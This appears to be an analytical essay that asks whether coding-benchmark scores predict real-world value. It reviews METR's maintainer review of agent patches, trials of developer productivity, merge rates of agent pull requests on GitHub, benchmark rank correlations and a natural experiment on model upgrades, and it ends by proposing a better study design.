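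| | Share of all tasks | Share of passing patches |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58% | 100% |
| Maintainers accepted | 23% | 40% |
| Accepted, after the correction | 33% | 58% |

In its summary, METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches even after the correction, but the share calculated from the averages is closer to 42%.

The correction is uncertain because it relies on 47 gold patches. The 95% interval for their 68% acceptance rate runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's own intervals don't account for this uncertainty. Across that range, the corrected share of passing patches that maintainers would reject runs from 28% to 51%. The comparison may also understate the agents' performance, because a maintainer who recognised a merged fix would probably accept it.

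Counting every failed patch as rejected could also understate the agents' performance, since some tests reject correct fixes. METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. The tasks weren't a random sample, and with so few of them, the true share with a valid failed patch could be as high as 19%. This result is compatible with OpenAI's finding that at least 16.4% of the benchmark's tasks are faulty.

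### What the maintainers objected to

The maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the issue or contained a bug, and some broke other code. Better tests could catch many of these faults, as SWE-ABS and STING did. Other patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards.

The mix of problems changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found functional faults in more of its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests, but many of the additional passing patches had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Claude models.

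*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a fault that ordinary tests would miss. The task was to create one function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning that a C++ program prints. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error stream. The output is the same as if the function had printed every line, but if someone later changed the function to write to a file, only the first line of each warning would go there.

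Some of the objections in METR's study were substantial. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being ready to merge, as a percentage. When METR counted patches above 80% as successful, the models' scores were still about half their test scores. About 85% of the gold patches reached 80%.

### First drafts

Each agent had one attempt and no chance to answer review comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The gold patches had already been through that process, so the study compares agents' first drafts with people's finished work. METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable patches, and it expects better prompts to fix many of the quality problems. For example, a context file could state the project's standards, although agents follow such files unevenly.

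METR also notes that it studied one benchmark with one scaffold, that the issues were old, and that the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks. Maintainers' standards may change as agents write more of the code. The models in the study are now more than a year old, so the rejection rate may be quite different for models that score around 96% today.

METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier comparison that was smaller and stricter, tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the human-written tests in 38% of runs. METR's researchers then read 15 of its patches in full and judged none ready to merge.

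Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting problems. The researchers estimated that each would take a person 26 minutes on average to fix, about a third of the time the original work took. With only four passing patches, the true share ready to merge could have been anywhere from zero to 60%. The tasks were also much larger than in the later study, with human-written patches averaging over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17.

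FrontierCode comes closest to repeating these studies with newer models. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write its 150 tasks and set the criteria for an acceptable patch, some of which cover quality and staying within the scope of the request. A patch that fails an essential criterion scores zero. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on the full set and 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks.

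Those scores suggest that agents still often fell short of maintainers' standards in mid-2026, but they can't be used to update METR's figure. Programs and language models, rather than maintainers, check each patch against the criteria. The essential criteria also include ordinary correctness, so we can't tell from a low score how many working patches failed on quality alone.

### Trials with and without AI

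METR's first trial of how AI affects developers' speed had 16 experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects, then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Between February and June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%, according to a February update (METR, 2026). The best models of that period solved 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, so AI could slow down experts on code they knew well even when models scored that high.

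The follow-up trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. A negative number means tasks took less time with AI.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16 developers) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

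METR considers the later figures unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

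One participant described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has three tasks like that, and seven that take two hours either way. AI would reduce the total from 74 hours to 20. But if the developer submits only the seven to the trial, it will find no effect. METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate the speedup, but it can't say by how much.

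Selection may have affected the first trial as well. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* describes holding back important, daunting, or large open-ended tasks from the trial. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to adjust the follow-up results for such choices. Its estimated speedup rises from 6% overall to about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect.

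Asking developers how much AI helps them is easier than measuring it, but less dependable. Developers in the first trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

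The trials compare work done with AI to work done without it, so they can't show whether a higher-scoring model helps more than a lower-scoring one.

### What a merge means

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examines a far larger sample, 33,596 public pull requests that agents opened on GitHub. Projects merged 71.5% of them. Merge rates ranged from 82.6% for OpenAI Codex to 43.0% for GitHub Copilot. Codex opened almost two-thirds of the pull requests, and the merge rate for the other four agents combined was 51%.

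Merge rates also varied by type of work. Projects merged 84% of documentation changes but only 55% of performance improvements. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) reports a merge rate of 65.0% for bug fixes, the closest match to SWE-bench.

These rates don't measure how often agents do acceptable work, because many of the merges involved little or no review. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that 57.7% of the merged pull requests in the same collection, which covers December 2024 to July 2025, were merged within six minutes. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 84.0% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review or only reviews by other agents. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

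A rejected pull request is also ambiguous evidence of an agent's performance. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 cases by hand. They found that 35.7% of the rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent, 31.2% were due to constraints in the project's workflow, and 33.1% had no visible explanation.

Differences in agents' merge rates also partly reflect differences between projects. Russo found that about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests stayed open was between projects, after accounting for the agent and the change itself. Projects differed more in how they handled agents' pull requests than in how they handled people's. The ranking of agents can also reverse in a different sample. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), a statistical model estimates a merge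 probability of 84.3% for Claude and 73.5% for Codex, whereas Claude Code's raw merge rate in the earlier data was 59.0%.

There is less evidence on revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The difference is modest, but the analysis leaves out code that nobody reviewed. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that a merge is weak evidence of the code's quality afterwards.

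### Ranking models

An instruction-following benchmark has the highest correlation with users' judgements. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) compared IFEval with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies. Across 23 models, the rank correlation was 0.919 for IFEval's loose score and 0.880 for its strict score.

This is surprising for a test that doesn't assess the content of replies. General ability probably explains much of it, since stronger models tend to score higher on almost any test and win more votes. Such a correlation shows that IFEval can separate weak models from strong ones, but it is little help in comparing two models that score 94% and 96%. *LIFEBench* (2025), which tests only instructions about length, had a rank correlation of at most 0.71 with Arena ratings, and several of the most highly rated models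 ranked very differently on the two. Votes on chat replies also don't measure whether a model will follow a company's formatting rules.

For coding, the correlations are weaker. *EDIT-Bench* (2025) tests models on code edits that developers requested in real use. Across 17 models, its scores had a correlation of 0.32 with SWE-bench scores. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, so the relationship could be absent or fairly strong. *BigCodeArena* (2025), which collects users' votes on code, had a rank correlation of 0.43 with BigCodeBench, a benchmark of Python tasks. *Copilot Arena* (2025) collected over 11,000 choices between pairs of suggestions inside developers' editors, and its ranking of ten models also differed from those of existing benchmarks. Most of this evidence concerns short pieces of code and older models rather than agents that work through a whole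 repository.

METR's maintainer study covered agents. It converted both kinds of result into a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a person.

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainer review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
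| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads on both measures, but GPT-5 falls from second place to joint last. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most SWE-bench tasks take a similar amount of time, but GPT-5's fall fits the maintainers' complaints about its code quality.

Companies with their own usage data could test rankings more directly. Jain writes in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the company's private benchmark matches users' experience of its coding tool better than public benchmarks do. The benchmark consists of real requests, many from the company's own code. But Jain doesn't give a correlation figure, and outsiders can't check the tasks or the user data.

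A large difference in scores is therefore reasonable evidence that one model is better, at least for work similar to the benchmark. A difference of a few points isn't, especially if the models come from different developers, because the code those models write may have different faults.

### Detecting progress

Over periods of a year or more, models with higher scores have also produced better work. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates rose. METR estimates that acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the comparison includes only models that led the field at their release. On scikit-learn, the difference reverses. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the gap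 between test scores and acceptance rates is growing.

Individual upgrades are harder to assess. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied a period when users lost access to a new model. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive forced the company to suspend access for 19 days. Most users went back to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro compared with Fable 5's 80.0%. The developers and their projects stayed the same while the model changed.

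Hua measured how the share of pull requests merged within seven days changed for 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and for 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Subtracting the second group's change from the first's removes the effect of anything that affected everyone, such as a holiday. Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

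Hua also examined five ordinary upgrades, in which developers chose to switch models. The merge rate fell by 0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). Across six upgrades with scores for both models, the newer model scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. The number of merged pull requests per week rose by 2.4% compared with developers who didn't switch (interval −4.9% to +10.2%).

Hua concludes that the benchmark gains didn't turn into more finished work. But the merge rate was a poor way to detect them because it had almost no room to rise. Before Fable 5's release, the developers who later used it already merged 92.7% of their pull requests within a week. Fable 5 failed about a third fewer tasks than Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, and a third fewer unmerged pull requests would have raised the merge rate by only 2.6 points. The suspension cut the developers' use of Fable 5 from 82% of their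 pull requests to 27%, not from all to none, so the expected effect would be about 1.4 points, the same as Hua's estimate. The interval around that estimate is too wide for the match to be strong evidence, but the result is compatible with the benchmark gain carrying over in full to merged pull requests.

The upgrades are stronger evidence against a benefit, since their interval excludes a gain of more than 0.2 points. However, unlike the suspension, they had no outside cause. When Hua subtracted the change among developers who didn't switch and gave each developer equal weight, the interval widened to 2.5 points on either side of zero.

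Merging is weak evidence of quality here. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% of the merges were by the pull request's own author, and 90% of the pull requests had no approval from anyone else. A better model might have saved these developers time or produced cleaner code without affecting whether they merged it. Hua suggests another explanation, that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. The length of their descriptions and the share of new features didn't change after an upgrade, which fits this explanation.

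Epoch AI looked for progress in the size of finished work. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each of 7,524 changes merged into OpenAI's Codex project between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced what the models estimated to be more than 24 hours' worth of work. This suggests real progress, but the estimates come from models, and large changes aren't always valuable. Better tools and new working habits may also have contributed to the increase.

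### The share of tasks done without help

This is the least reliable of the three predictions. In METR's study, which used tasks from the benchmark itself, the average pass rate on the tests was 58%, but the corrected acceptance rate was 33%. Other work may be less suited to agents. Hua cites a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, published in December 2025, in which more than half said they could fully hand over at most 20% of their work.

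A benchmark score is only one of the numbers needed to estimate how much of a team's work an agent can finish without help. Suppose an agent scores 95% on a benchmark, 40% of the team's tasks resemble the benchmark's, and maintainers accept 60% of the agent's passing patches unchanged. If the agent can do none of the other tasks alone, it will finish 0.40 × 0.95 × 0.60, or about 23%, of the team's work. If it can do half of the other tasks, it will finish about 53%.

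A benchmark score could also underestimate how well an agent does in real work. An agent that can ask questions and revise its patch may finish tasks it would fail in a single attempt, although it would have some help.

### A study that could settle it

Few studies have tested these predictions directly. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (November 2026) still listed predictive relationships among the evidence needed to support broad claims about coding ability. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) argues that SWE-bench rankings may misrepresent how models compare on other kinds of engineering work.

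A better study would combine METR's independent reviewers with Hua's real tasks:

1. **Sample all the work.** Researchers would draw tasks at random from everything that arrives in a range of public and private projects, before anyone decides which ones suit an agent.
2. **Assign models at random.** Each task would go to one of several models with known benchmark scores, all with the same budget and a scaffold that suits them.
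3. **Review blind.** A maintainer who didn't request the work and doesn't know which model did it would accept the patch or ask for changes. Some patches in the queue would be new work by people.
4. **Allow revision.** The agent would answer comments for a fixed number of rounds, while the researchers record the reviewer's time and any bugs that appear later.

The share of patches accepted in the first round, with no human edits, would estimate how much agents can do alone. The models' ranking and the change between successive versions would test the other two predictions.

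Such a study would need about 390 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 50% and 60%. Ten models would require 3,900 first reviews, 13 times the number of patches METR's maintainers read. Giving every model the same tasks would reduce the number of reviews needed, because the results could then be paired.
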